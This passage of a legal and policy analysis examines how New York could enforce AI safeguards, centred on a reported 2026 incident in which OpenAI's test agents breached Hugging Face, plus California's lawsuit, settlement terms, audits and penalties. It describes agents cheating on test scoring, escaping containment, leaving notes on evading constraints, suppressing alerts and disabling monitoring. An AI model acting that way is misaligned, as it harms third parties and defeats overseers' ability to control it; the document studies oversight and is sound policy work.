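Tests also go out of date as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models already scored too highly for the tests to distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. If a regulation had required those tests, developers would have had to keep running them after the results stopped being informative. A rule on encrypting model weights or on who may copy them would stay useful for much longer, if the new office in the Department has the power to make one. For dangerous-capability tests, a regulator could more sensibly require developers to replace any test that saturates than require specific tests by name.

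## Applying the method with and without an AI incident

Most of the six tests depend on evidence of what a company knew and did before something went wrong. A good deal of this evidence exists for one incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. A developer with weak testing and no incident leaves much less evidence, even if its models are more dangerous.

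### The break-in at Hugging Face

An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. In a report for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

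The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

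New York's safeguards law, § 899-bb, fits these facts badly because it protects only private information. If the five datasets had contained New Yorkers' Social Security numbers, the Attorney General could have asked whether Hugging Face or its customers had protected them reasonably. The law still would not have covered how OpenAI ran its tests. The RAISE Act was not yet in force. The general ban on unfair and deceptive practices is the most likely basis for a New York case, and the six tests could help organize the evidence.

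### The evidence against OpenAI

OpenAI's own practice elsewhere is strong evidence against it. *OpenAI's The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead (2026)* explains that the company's public products run with protections that it did not apply in this test, such as classifiers and an automatic review of what agents do. OpenAI had also built monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

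OpenAI had a good reason not to use classifiers that block hacking, because they would have spoiled its measurement of how well the models could hack at their best. That reason doesn't explain the missing monitors, which can watch a model without limiting it. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had in late August, which it had improved with hindsight from the investigation, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An investigator would need to run the July version on the same records, and find out who decided to leave these evaluations unmonitored and why.

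OpenAI also had several warnings, which its technical report describes.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not understand the significance of the agents' communications |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to agents in a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
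| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the service offline and blocked the known weaknesses; evaluations resumed on 7 July |

The June alert is probably the most damaging. Unlike the warnings to Illuminate, it concerned the same kind of test that led to the break-in, and OpenAI's responders had seen that agents were using a message board. OpenAI could answer that it did act in July, that the agents then used a previously unknown flaw, and that the signs are clear only in hindsight. OpenAI concedes in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", whereas the technical report says only that they "could have".

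To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, an investigator would need the staff's messages and a sample of the other alerts they handled that month. Letting the run continue would look less careless if dozens of similar alerts had come to nothing.

Fifteen state attorneys general, not including New York's, had already asked OpenAI to preserve records of this kind. They wrote on 3 August that agents had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's constraints, and that monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They took these claims from news reports, so the letter is more useful as a list of leads than as proof. Their request covers any complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing, which would be the best evidence of what employees had proposed before the break-in.

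Industry custom is harder to use against OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports METR's testimony to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. OpenAI could therefore argue that close human supervision was not the custom. But OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these evaluations, so it may have fallen short of even that modest custom. An investigator would have to find out how Anthropic and Google isolated and monitored their own hacking tests in July 2026.

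The test for sensitive data needs some adapting because the main danger here came from the models. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on some of its most capable models and told them to find ways to attack software, which surely called for strong containment. OpenAI could point out that the damage was limited and its customers' data was unaffected. An investigator would also need to know what else the agents could have reached, and whether anyone at OpenAI had worked this out beforehand.

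OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and agents that led each other astray. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI could fairly say it had not meant to set impossible tasks. But in assessing EyeMed's mailbox, the Attorney General reasoned that one weakness can make another worse. Removing a model's restraints is riskier if nobody is monitoring it, and OpenAI had chosen to remove them without monitoring. Any risk assessment of the whole arrangement from before the 7 July restart would be important evidence.

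The later repairs add less. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, use tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These measures were evidently feasible, at least if OpenAI accepted some extra computing and delay. OpenAI could answer that it learned it needed them from an unprecedented attack. An investigator would want to know whether anyone had proposed them before July.

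Outsiders know far more about this incident than about most data breaches, but Wijk and colleagues had only six days on OpenAI's premises and did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its repairs. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

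The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations of such incidents to establish which safeguards were active, whether training had reinforced the behavior, and whether the planned fixes would work. Those questions are mostly about why the agents misbehaved. The Attorney General would also have to ask why the managers let the tests continue.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September as part of a formal investigation (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November, about four months after the break-in. New York, by comparison, took more than four years to sue National General.

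California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws, neither written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law of public nuisance covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

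He calls the testing environment "flawed and exploitable" and the monitoring inadequate. He also accuses OpenAI of removing protections that its public models have, missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped, and breaking its internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were secure. Much of this reasoning also appears in New York's settlements, especially the comparison with the company's own practice and the ignored warnings.

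Bonta also says that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. According to Xinhua's summary of the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. An investigator would need the details of every incident. If most were trivial, they would not prove much, but a series of serious escapes before July would have made the attack on Hugging Face much easier to foresee.

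Some of Bonta's other evidence is less relevant to what OpenAI knew in July. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites later OpenAI research that found more capable models are harder to supervise. This evidence may support a court order about future testing, but it came too late to count as a warning. Using a company's safety research against it may also discourage others from publishing theirs.

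OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. A separate lawsuit partly supports his first point. Four advocacy groups are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same Unfair Competition Law, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes incidents involving Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But OpenAI could have foreseen a danger that the whole industry knew about.

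Bonta wants court orders to end the alleged practices and the nuisance, repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. As in New York, the total penalty depends heavily on what counts as one violation. It would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents and $5 billion if it counted a million misled users.

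Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on them as of early December.

New York's Attorney General could try a nuisance claim too, though such claims have had mixed results in the state's courts. An appeals court rejected one against gun manufacturers in 2003, partly because criminals' actions came between the sale of a gun and the harm. In 2021 a jury found the drug company Teva liable for a public nuisance over opioids. OpenAI ran the agents itself, so its connection to the harm is more direct than a gun manufacturer's.

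### Enforcement without a breach

The fifteen attorneys general also told OpenAI to stop this kind of hacking test until it could show that it had the tests under control. Their concern is understandable, but a developer that never tested its models for hacking would have avoided this incident while knowing less about what it was releasing. If states investigate only after something goes wrong, they may be harder on a developer that tests than on one that does not.

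In theory, New York can avoid this. A company can violate § 899-bb without suffering a breach, and § 349 lets the Attorney General seek an injunction against a company that is about to break the law. In practice, weak safeguards are hard to find because companies have to report breaches but not poor security programs.

The office had acted against companies for weak security without a known theft even before the SHIELD Act. In 2017 it settled with Safetech, a maker of Bluetooth locks, after researchers reported that the locks sent passwords unencrypted. In 2018 it settled with five companies, including Western Union, Priceline and Equifax, over a flaw in their mobile apps that could have let someone on the same Wi-Fi network intercept passwords or card numbers. The office found the flaw by testing dozens of apps itself.

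The 2020 agreement with Zoom is better known but less clear-cut. Zoom's use had grown enormously at the start of the pandemic. Strangers were disrupting meetings, and the company had advertised end-to-end encryption although it held keys that could decrypt the calls. The Attorney General's office wrote to Zoom at the end of March and reached an agreement on 7 May. Zoom paid no penalty but promised to maintain a security program, assess its risks, review its code and test its defenses every year.

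The office therefore acted without waiting for a database theft, and it obtained changes in under six weeks. But intruders had already entered users' meetings, and Zoom had made a questionable claim about its encryption. The agreement also does not mention the SHIELD Act, so it is weak evidence of how the office would enforce § 899-bb against a company with no incident.

The credential-stuffing inquiry shows that the office can look for problems that companies have not reported. But attackers had already gotten into customers' accounts, and the inquiry did not lead to a finding that anyone's safeguards were unreasonable. Among SHIELD Act cases, Wegmans still comes closest to enforcement without a breach.

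In all these cases, the office could point to a specific flaw, a false claim or compromised accounts. It could look for flaws in AI models in the same way, by hiring testers to try known jailbreaks on a released model. This might quickly show that a filter was weak, but it would not show whether the model could give real help with a biological weapon, which takes specialists to judge, or how the developer handles unreleased models.

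### A developer with weak testing and no incident

The developer with the easy questionnaire on biological weapons is a harder case. Suppose it has now used the questionnaire on three models and released them all, and nobody is known to have misused them.

There is now little evidence for several of the tests. There are no repairs to examine, and a company that hardly tests its models will have few warnings in its files. The danger test does not distinguish this developer from its rivals, whose models could be just as dangerous. The developer's own practice would help only if it had tested an earlier model more thoroughly or other risks more carefully.

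Custom could establish that responsible developers test for biological risks, but the questionnaire is a kind of test, so the investigator would have to show that it was too weak to be reasonable. Experts could show this by giving the model a harder test and comparing the results. If the model passed the questionnaire but gave useful help in the harder test, the investigator could point to a specific flaw, as with the mobile apps. If the model gave no useful help in the harder test, the developer's testing might still have been careless, but there would be little evidence that better testing would have changed anything.

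The absence of an incident is weak evidence that the developer is safe. Under the statistical "rule of three", if an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, its probability could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Three releases without an incident are too few for the rule to be useful. Even after thirty, the probability could be about one in ten per release, and the next model may be more dangerous than any before it.

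### The value of preventing a rare catastrophe

The cost-benefit test does not need an incident, but for a catastrophe its answer depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows.

Suppose that a catastrophe would cause $100 billion of harm and that a safeguard costs $10 million. The safeguard is worth buying if

$10 million < (fall in probability) × $100 billion

| Fall in probability | Value of the harm avoided | Result for a $10 million safeguard |
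|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $100,000 | Fails: it costs 100 times what it saves |
| One in ten thousand | $10 million | Breaks even |
| One in a thousand | $100 million | Passes: it saves ten times what it costs |

One expert could sincerely testify to the first figure and another to the last, and a judge would have no good way to choose between them. By the rule of three, showing that the probability was below one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 releases without a catastrophe. Only a few companies train frontier models, so this evidence will never exist.

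The size of the harm is also uncertain. The same safeguard would have to cut the probability by one in a hundred if the harm were $1 billion, about the RAISE Act's threshold for catastrophic property damage, but a cut of one in a million would be enough if the harm were $10 trillion.

The calculation can still settle some cases. A safeguard that costs $50,000 would need to reduce the probability by only one in two million, so a developer would need a good reason to leave it out. A safeguard may also pay for itself by preventing ordinary harm. If a filter against phishing saves people $20 million a year, a developer can justify spending $10 million on it without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

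In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner suggested running the calculation backwards, dividing the amount spent on prevention by the size of the loss to find the probability that the spending implies. A developer that considers the $10 million safeguard and rejects it as too expensive is acting as if it would reduce the probability by less than one in ten thousand. An investigator could ask what evidence the developer had for this, and whether its own researchers had written down a higher figure. The answers could show that the company had ignored its own estimate or never made one, though they would not reveal the true probability.

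### Shavell on liability and regulation

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) offers a way to decide whether the law should wait for harm before acting. Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, and the prospect of paying encourages care, while regulation sets requirements beforehand. Shavell compared them on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

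Knowledge often favors liability, because a company usually knows its own risks and the cost of reducing them better than a regulator does. Running costs usually do too, since courts get involved only when harm occurs, while a regulator has to supervise everyone. The other two points favor regulation if the harm could exceed what the company owns, or if it is so widespread, delayed or hard to trace that the company may escape a lawsuit.

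Ability to pay matters most for catastrophes. If the $10 million safeguard reduces the chance of $100 billion in harm by one in a thousand, it is worth $100 million to society. But a developer with only $5 billion in assets cannot lose more than that, so the safeguard reduces its expected liability by only $5 million. The developer would save money by leaving the safeguard out, even if a court were certain to hold it responsible.

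New York's penalties do not close this gap. The penalty for a first violation of the RAISE Act is at most $1 million, so a company would not have enough reason to spend $10 million just to avoid the penalty, even if it were sure to be caught.

The Hugging Face incident shows why the victim of an AI incident may not sue. In OpenAI's first statement on the break-in (OpenAI, 2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said his company was grateful for the collaboration. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to its models for cyber defense. A company in that position may prefer a good relationship to a lawsuit, so a public official may be the only one who will bring the case.

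One reply is that the law can make liability stronger. A state could require developers to carry insurance, and insurers might then insist on better testing, although they would have the same trouble estimating the risk. Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages before a catastrophe happens, in smaller cases where the developer can afford to pay, to reflect the much larger harm the developer risked. The Hugging Face incident might qualify, since the damage was small and the behavior alarming, but the court would still need to estimate how much larger the harm could have been and how likely it was.

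Another reply is that regulators may know too little to write good requirements. This is a serious objection to a fixed test for biological risk, but much less serious for rules that developers must monitor hacking tests or tell senior staff when an agent escapes. A regulator can see why these rules are useful without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

In many settings, Shavell favored combining a regulatory minimum with liability, which would encourage further care where a company knows of dangers that the regulator has missed. Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson gave another reason for combining them in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990). If companies are unsure how much care a court will demand, liability for negligence can lead them to take too little or too much, and a minimum set in advance can correct the shortfall. Section 899-bb leaves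 companies with this uncertainty, and a general duty of reasonable AI safeguards would leave developers with more.

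## What an order to improve AI safeguards would contain

A settlement can replace some of this uncertainty with specific duties, but only for the company that signs it. It can also require more than the law does. The RAISE Act does not require adequate safeguards, but a developer accused of breaking its own framework might agree to improve its safeguards to end the case. The Attorney General's settlements with EyeMed and Illuminate contain terms that the office could reuse. Most would suit a developer's computer security with little change. They would suit the models themselves less well, partly because they depend on auditors and accepted measures that AI safety mostly lacks.

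### The terms and their AI versions

In 2022 the New York Attorney General gave EyeMed a fairly short list of duties. The Attorney General's 2025 agreement with Illuminate is stricter about management and outside checks, but it does not require the signed certificates that EyeMed had to provide. The last column of the table is a rough draft of what each term could require of a frontier developer.

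| Term | EyeMed | Illuminate | Draft for a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written program | Review at least yearly | Review at least yearly; document the risks | Cover dangerous-capability tests, safeguards and the company's own use of its models |
| Person in charge | A qualified employee | A qualified person who reports to the chief executive and the board at least twice a year | The same, plus a report to the board before each major release |
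| Risk assessment and testing | Regular penetration tests (simulated attacks) | At least yearly | Before each release or large training run, and after any serious incident |
| Serious weaknesses | Follow industry standards | Fix or mitigate within 30 days of detection | Restrict the model at once; repair it by a set date |
| Outside audit | None | One within a year, then yearly for three years | Review by experts with access to models, staff and records |
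| Officer's certificate | Within 60 days, then yearly for three years | None | Certify which tests the company ran and who saw the results |
| Alternative measures | No general clause | Allowed for three access controls if equivalent and widely adopted | Allowed if tests show that the alternative works as well |
| Expiry | No general end date | Most duties end after seven years | Three years, with an option to renew |

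Both companies promised a program "reasonably designed" to protect data, which is nearly the wording that made the FTC's order in *LabMD* unenforceable. A company that has agreed to a vague term has less reason to object to it, but the Attorney General would still have to prove a violation.

The more useful term in the Illuminate settlement requires the company to assess, at least once a year, whether its safeguards are sufficient for the risks it has identified, and to change the program if they are not. The RAISE Act requires a developer only to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its mitigations. An order with this term would also require the developer to change mitigations it found inadequate. Since there is no agreed standard for what is sufficient for a frontier model, the order should require the developer to write down its criteria for passing before it sees the test results.

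The person in charge must have credentials that suit the job. Information security has well-known professional certificates, but no established equivalent exists for judging whether a model might deceive its developer. An order could instead require specific experience, such as having run dangerous-capability tests.

Some evidence supports reporting to the board. In 2020 the FTC decided to require companies under order to give their boards written copies of their security programs. According to Paul Hastings' *The US Federal Trade Commission Articulates a Strengthened Approach*, the FTC relied on studies suggesting that companies protect data better when their boards pay more attention to it. Such boards may also approve more spending on security, so attention alone may not explain the difference. Reporting twice a year is also too infrequent for AI. At OpenAI, about six weeks passed between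 the first sign of trouble in late May 2026 and the break-in at Hugging Face, so the whole incident could have occurred between two board reports.

### Yearly tests and thirty-day repairs

A yearly assessment suits a customer database that changes slowly, but AI models can change within months. OpenAI shelved one version of Astra in September 2026 and released the next in November. A developer could pass its assessment in January and spend most of the year running models that the assessment didn't cover. The tests themselves also go out of date, as Anthropic's tests for automated research did.

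The RAISE Act's reports on internal use come more often, normally every three months. But Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* calls for a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, so it is somewhat unclear whether a developer that made no assessment would have to send anything. An order could settle this by requiring the assessment itself.

A change in the model or in how the company uses it is a better trigger than the calendar. Illuminate must already adjust its program after any change it has reason to know could make the program less effective. For a developer, the order could list the changes that count, such as a new model, a large increase in training, or giving a model access to the internet.

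Illuminate must rate its security weaknesses on an established scale, such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and address critical or high-severity ones within thirty days of detection. An AI developer could do the same for a security flaw in the environment where it tests its agents. But model behavior has no accepted severity scale, and retraining a model that deceives its supervisors may take longer than thirty days or fail.

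Thirty days is far too long for other problems. OpenAI's security tool flagged the agents on 27 June, and they were inside Hugging Face's systems two weeks later. The order should therefore separate stopping the danger from repairing its cause. The Illuminate settlement allows this by letting the company mitigate a weakness instead of fixing it.

The FTC has proposed requiring another company, Illusory Systems, to have something close to an emergency stop. The company, which does business as Nomad, runs a service for transferring digital assets and lost more than $100 million of them in 2022 after attackers exploited a flaw in its code. Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders with Illuminate Education* quotes the proposed order as requiring "a way to quickly pause or limit the functioning of" systems that take irrevocable actions, for use if they behave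 unexpectedly. The wording would need hardly any change to cover AI agents. The order would also have to require monitoring, because a way to pause agents would not help if nobody was watching them.

If a deadline starts at detection, a company can also avoid it by not looking for problems. Illuminate's separate duties to test and monitor reduce this risk. An AI order would need such duties even more, because finding a dangerous ability can take weeks of work that a developer might prefer not to do.

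### Equivalent measures and old rules

Illuminate may substitute alternatives only for the requirements to change cryptographic keys regularly, remove passwords and keys from code, and follow Amazon's best practices for managing access keys. Any substitute must be "widely adopted" and equally secure. The company must still close the accounts of people who leave.

This works because thousands of companies manage keys in the cloud. But only a handful train frontier models, and a new way of monitoring them may be better than the old one because a single company has just invented it. Keeping the words "widely adopted" in the order would lock the developer into its current methods. The Department of Financial Services' rule on multi-factor authentication is a better model because it requires equal security and a signature rather than wide adoption.

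The developer would still have to show that the substitute works as well as the existing safeguard. One way is to plant violations and count how many each monitor catches. If the existing monitor catches 180 of 200, the developer could switch to a substitute that catches at least 180 of the same 200, provided that nobody had tuned the substitute on them. The comparison would fail if the model recognized the planted cases and behaved differently in real ones, and it could not test safeguards against events too rare or dangerous to stage.

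EyeMed's settlement shows why an order needs a good way to update its terms. The company must make its staff change their passwords at least every ninety days. NIST had advised against routine password changes since 2017, because people respond by choosing weaker, more predictable passwords. The requirement was arguably out of date when EyeMed agreed to it, but the settlement has no general expiry date, and both sides would have to sign an amendment to remove the requirement.

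Illuminate's main duties expire in October 2032, seven years after the settlement took effect. That is a long time in AI. A seven-year order signed in late 2019 would run until late 2026, but it would have been written for GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a page. Three years with an option to renew seems more sensible, although a shorter order also gives the company more reason to wait for it to expire.

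Both settlements also continue to apply if someone buys the business. A buyer of Illuminate's products must take over the security duties, and so must any company that runs one of them. The same term could apply when a developer sells a model or licenses it to a cloud company, but not when the developer has published the model's weights, because anyone could have downloaded them without signing anything.

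### Who would do the audits

Illuminate must hire an independent auditor who uses procedures and standards "generally accepted in the profession". Data security has such a profession, but the few groups with experience in AI safety, such as METR, do not yet agree on methods. Even METR had only six days on site for its review of the Hugging Face break-in. If several developers came under order at once, there might not be enough qualified people to review them all.

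The final RAISE Act does not require outside audits. It requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, which a developer could perhaps satisfy by saying it uses very few. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the bill originally required large developers to hire auditors to verify their compliance and send yearly reports to the Attorney General. Lawmakers removed these requirements before passing the bill, so the removal was not one of the governor's later changes. California's law has no audit requirement either, although the state's working group on AI policy had recommended one. An audit term in a settlement would therefore add to developers' existing obligations.

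An order could limit the burden by dividing the work between ordinary security auditors and the scarce specialists. The auditors could check who has access to the model weights and whether the monitors are running. The specialists could then concentrate on the capability tests and on whether the results justify releasing the model.

### The record of audits ordered by the FTC

The FTC has required outside assessments for much longer than New York, and the early results were poor. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, Gray (2018) examined the public versions of assessments of Google and Facebook under orders from 2011 and 2012. Google's assessor checked seven general points, such as whether the company had a written privacy program, employees working on it and a process for assessing risks. The evidence included the fact that Google had a public privacy policy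 and gave some staff privacy training.

The companies had chosen a type of review that starts from management's claims. Gray describes how this can become circular when managers assert that their program is reasonable and the assessor certifies it based on that assertion. One security expert whom Gray quotes compares such a certificate to a high jump over a bar that the company designed itself. Another explains that an assessor checks that the company has a password rule, while an auditor tries to set a weak password.

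The distinction matters just as much for AI. A reviewer could confirm that a developer has a policy on biological risk, a committee and a signed test report without learning whether the model would help someone make a pathogen. A developer that tested its model with an easy questionnaire would pass this kind of review.

Facebook's best-known privacy failure happened while its order was in force. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained and used millions of people's data without their consent, and *Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment* (2025) notes that both the company's compliance program and the required audits missed it. In a separate episode, an assessor found a problem with how Facebook's partners handled user data but dismissed it, according to press reports summarized in IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* (2018). A better test would have helped in the first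 case, while the second needed someone more independent to take the result seriously.

ChoicePoint, a data broker, is a closer parallel to an AI developer with a faulty monitor. It came under an FTC order in 2006 after selling personal data to criminals. In 2008 it switched off a tool that monitored access to one of its databases and did not notice for four months, during which an intruder searched the records of 13,750 people. ChoicePoint paid $275,000 in 2009. The gap in Anthropic's classifiers lasted almost three times as long as ChoicePoint's lapse in monitoring.

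These cases show that orders can fail, but not how often. Nobody hears about the breaches that an order prevents, and companies under order had worse problems to begin with, so some were likely to fail again. A fair test would compare companies under order with similar companies that were not, but neither Gray nor IAPP attempted this.

An order also makes the next violation more expensive. Gray explains that the government can seek fines for breaking an FTC order without proving that consumers were harmed, whereas a company usually pays nothing in a first privacy case if consumers lost no money. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue the year before, to settle claims that it had broken its order.

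The FTC has since tightened the terms of its orders, as *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020) explains. Assessors must now identify the evidence for their conclusions, including independent sampling, interviews and documents. Paul Hastings adds that they must give the agency their supporting material on request and cannot withhold it as confidential or privileged. The agency can also approve or reject the assessor every two years.

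Illuminate is also subject to this newer kind of order. The FTC brought its own case over the same breach and finalized its order in June 2026, according to EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026). Alston & Bird report that the federal order requires an initial outside assessment and another every two years for ten years. The proposed version also required the head of security to certify compliance every year. New York's audits end around October 2029, three years before the duties they check, so the federal assessments will cover those last three years.

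New York's audit term is weaker in other ways. The state has no power to approve the auditor, and the settlement does not mention the auditor's working papers. Only the first report goes to the state automatically, while Illuminate keeps the later ones and provides them on request. An AI order should borrow the FTC's version, but the power to reject a poor auditor is much less useful when few others are available.

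Public comment might help too. IAPP complained in 2018 that it saw no sign that the FTC had ever adopted a privacy suggestion from the public. But EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, says the final Illuminate order includes many of the group's recommendations on limiting data. The New York settlement had no comment period. If an AI order were open to comment for a month, researchers might point out that a required test was already too easy.

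### The money compared

Illuminate's $1.7 million came to about $1 for each New York student affected. The medical transcription settlement of November 2026 costs far less at first. Smalley reports that the Perry Johnson companies owe $300,000 now and another $9.7 million if they fail to make the required changes, which include multi-factor authentication, encryption and yearly risk assessments. The $300,000 covers four states, and *Medical data breach settlement requires reforms after 4.2 million New Yorkers affected* (2026) reports that New York's share is $100,000. That is about 2.4 cents per affected New Yorker.

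The RAISE Act's penalty limits, set in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), are tiny compared with a large developer's revenue. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute.

| Case or law | Amount | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Illuminate | $1.7 million | $1 per New York student |
| Perry Johnson, due now | $300,000 | About 2 cents per person affected nationwide |
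| Perry Johnson, if it breaks the terms | $10 million in total | About 75 cents per person affected nationwide |
| RAISE Act, first violation | Up to $1 million | About 8 minutes of Anthropic's revenue |
| RAISE Act, each later violation | Up to $3 million | About 23 minutes of Anthropic's revenue |

For comparison, Israel (2026), in *Attorney General James secures $18M settlement with 23andMe over 2023 data breach*, reports a payment that works out to about $2.60 for each of the genetic testing company's nearly seven million affected customers. Per-person figures are of little use for frontier AI, where a serious violation may have no identifiable victims. Revenue is also an imperfect measure, since a company pays fines out of its profits or its investors' money, but the fines are so small relative to revenue that a better measure would hardly change the conclusion. Even twenty violations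 in one case, each fined at the maximum, would cost $58 million, or less than eight hours of revenue.

The Perry Johnson settlement has the most promising structure. A company has a financial reason to carry out the reforms if

cost of the reforms < chance of being caught × suspended penalty

With a 50% chance of being caught, the $9.7 million threat would justify spending up to $4.85 million on security. The suspended amount is more than thirty times the initial payment, whereas in the Boston Children's Health Physicians settlement it was only about half. A small initial payment also leaves the company more money for the repairs, but the larger threat would do little to deter a company that could not pay it.

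The same structure would be harder to use under the RAISE Act. A developer's lawyers would not agree to a suspended penalty much larger than the state could win in court, which is $3 million for a single violation after the first. If the developer had a 50% chance of being caught, that penalty would justify spending only $1.5 million on safeguards. The Attorney General would have more leverage with several violations, or with a claim under § 349, where the maximum could be very large if a court counted each misled customer separately.

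### Publicity, court orders and discovery

People often reply that developers fear other consequences more than fines. Stephen Breidenbach, a lawyer quoted by Ledda, thinks the Perry Johnson settlement is valuable because it forces the companies to do what they should have done already and provides for checking that they do it. The reply is at least partly right for a large developer, but each of these consequences has limits.

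Publicity hurts some offenders much more than others. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), by Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, found that companies caught falsifying their accounts lost over seven times as much through damage to their reputations as they paid in legal penalties. But *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), by Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly, found that polluters' market value fell by only about as much as their legal penalties, which leaves little loss from reputation. Investors and customers probably avoid a company that may cheat them, but have less reason to avoid one that harms strangers.

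By that reasoning, publicity would strongly deter a developer from lying to its business customers about security. It would be a weaker deterrent against taking a small risk of a catastrophe, since most of the people at risk are not the developer's customers. Researchers who care about safety might refuse to work for such a developer, which could matter more to an AI company than to a factory.

Discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents, could be more damaging. Internal messages about an ignored warning would interest other regulators, private plaintiffs and the press. California's investigators, for example, reportedly learned of far more cases of lost control at OpenAI than the company had disclosed. But a company can avoid discovery by settling early. The public learned what Illuminate had done from 24 paragraphs of findings, and what EyeMed had done from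 ten. Fear of discovery may help the Attorney General get better terms, but settling to avoid it keeps most of the evidence private.

A court order that restricted a model would probably be the strongest deterrent. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, losing 1% of revenue for a week would cost about $13 million, more than four times the RAISE Act's highest penalty for a single violation. A settlement like EyeMed's or Illuminate's does not carry this threat directly, because it is not a court order and breaking it is not contempt of court. To get an order, the Attorney General would have to sue, probably under § 63(12), and ask for terms definite enough for a judge to enforce. "Do not run hacking tests without a working monitor" would qualify, but "maintain reasonable AI safeguards" probably would not.
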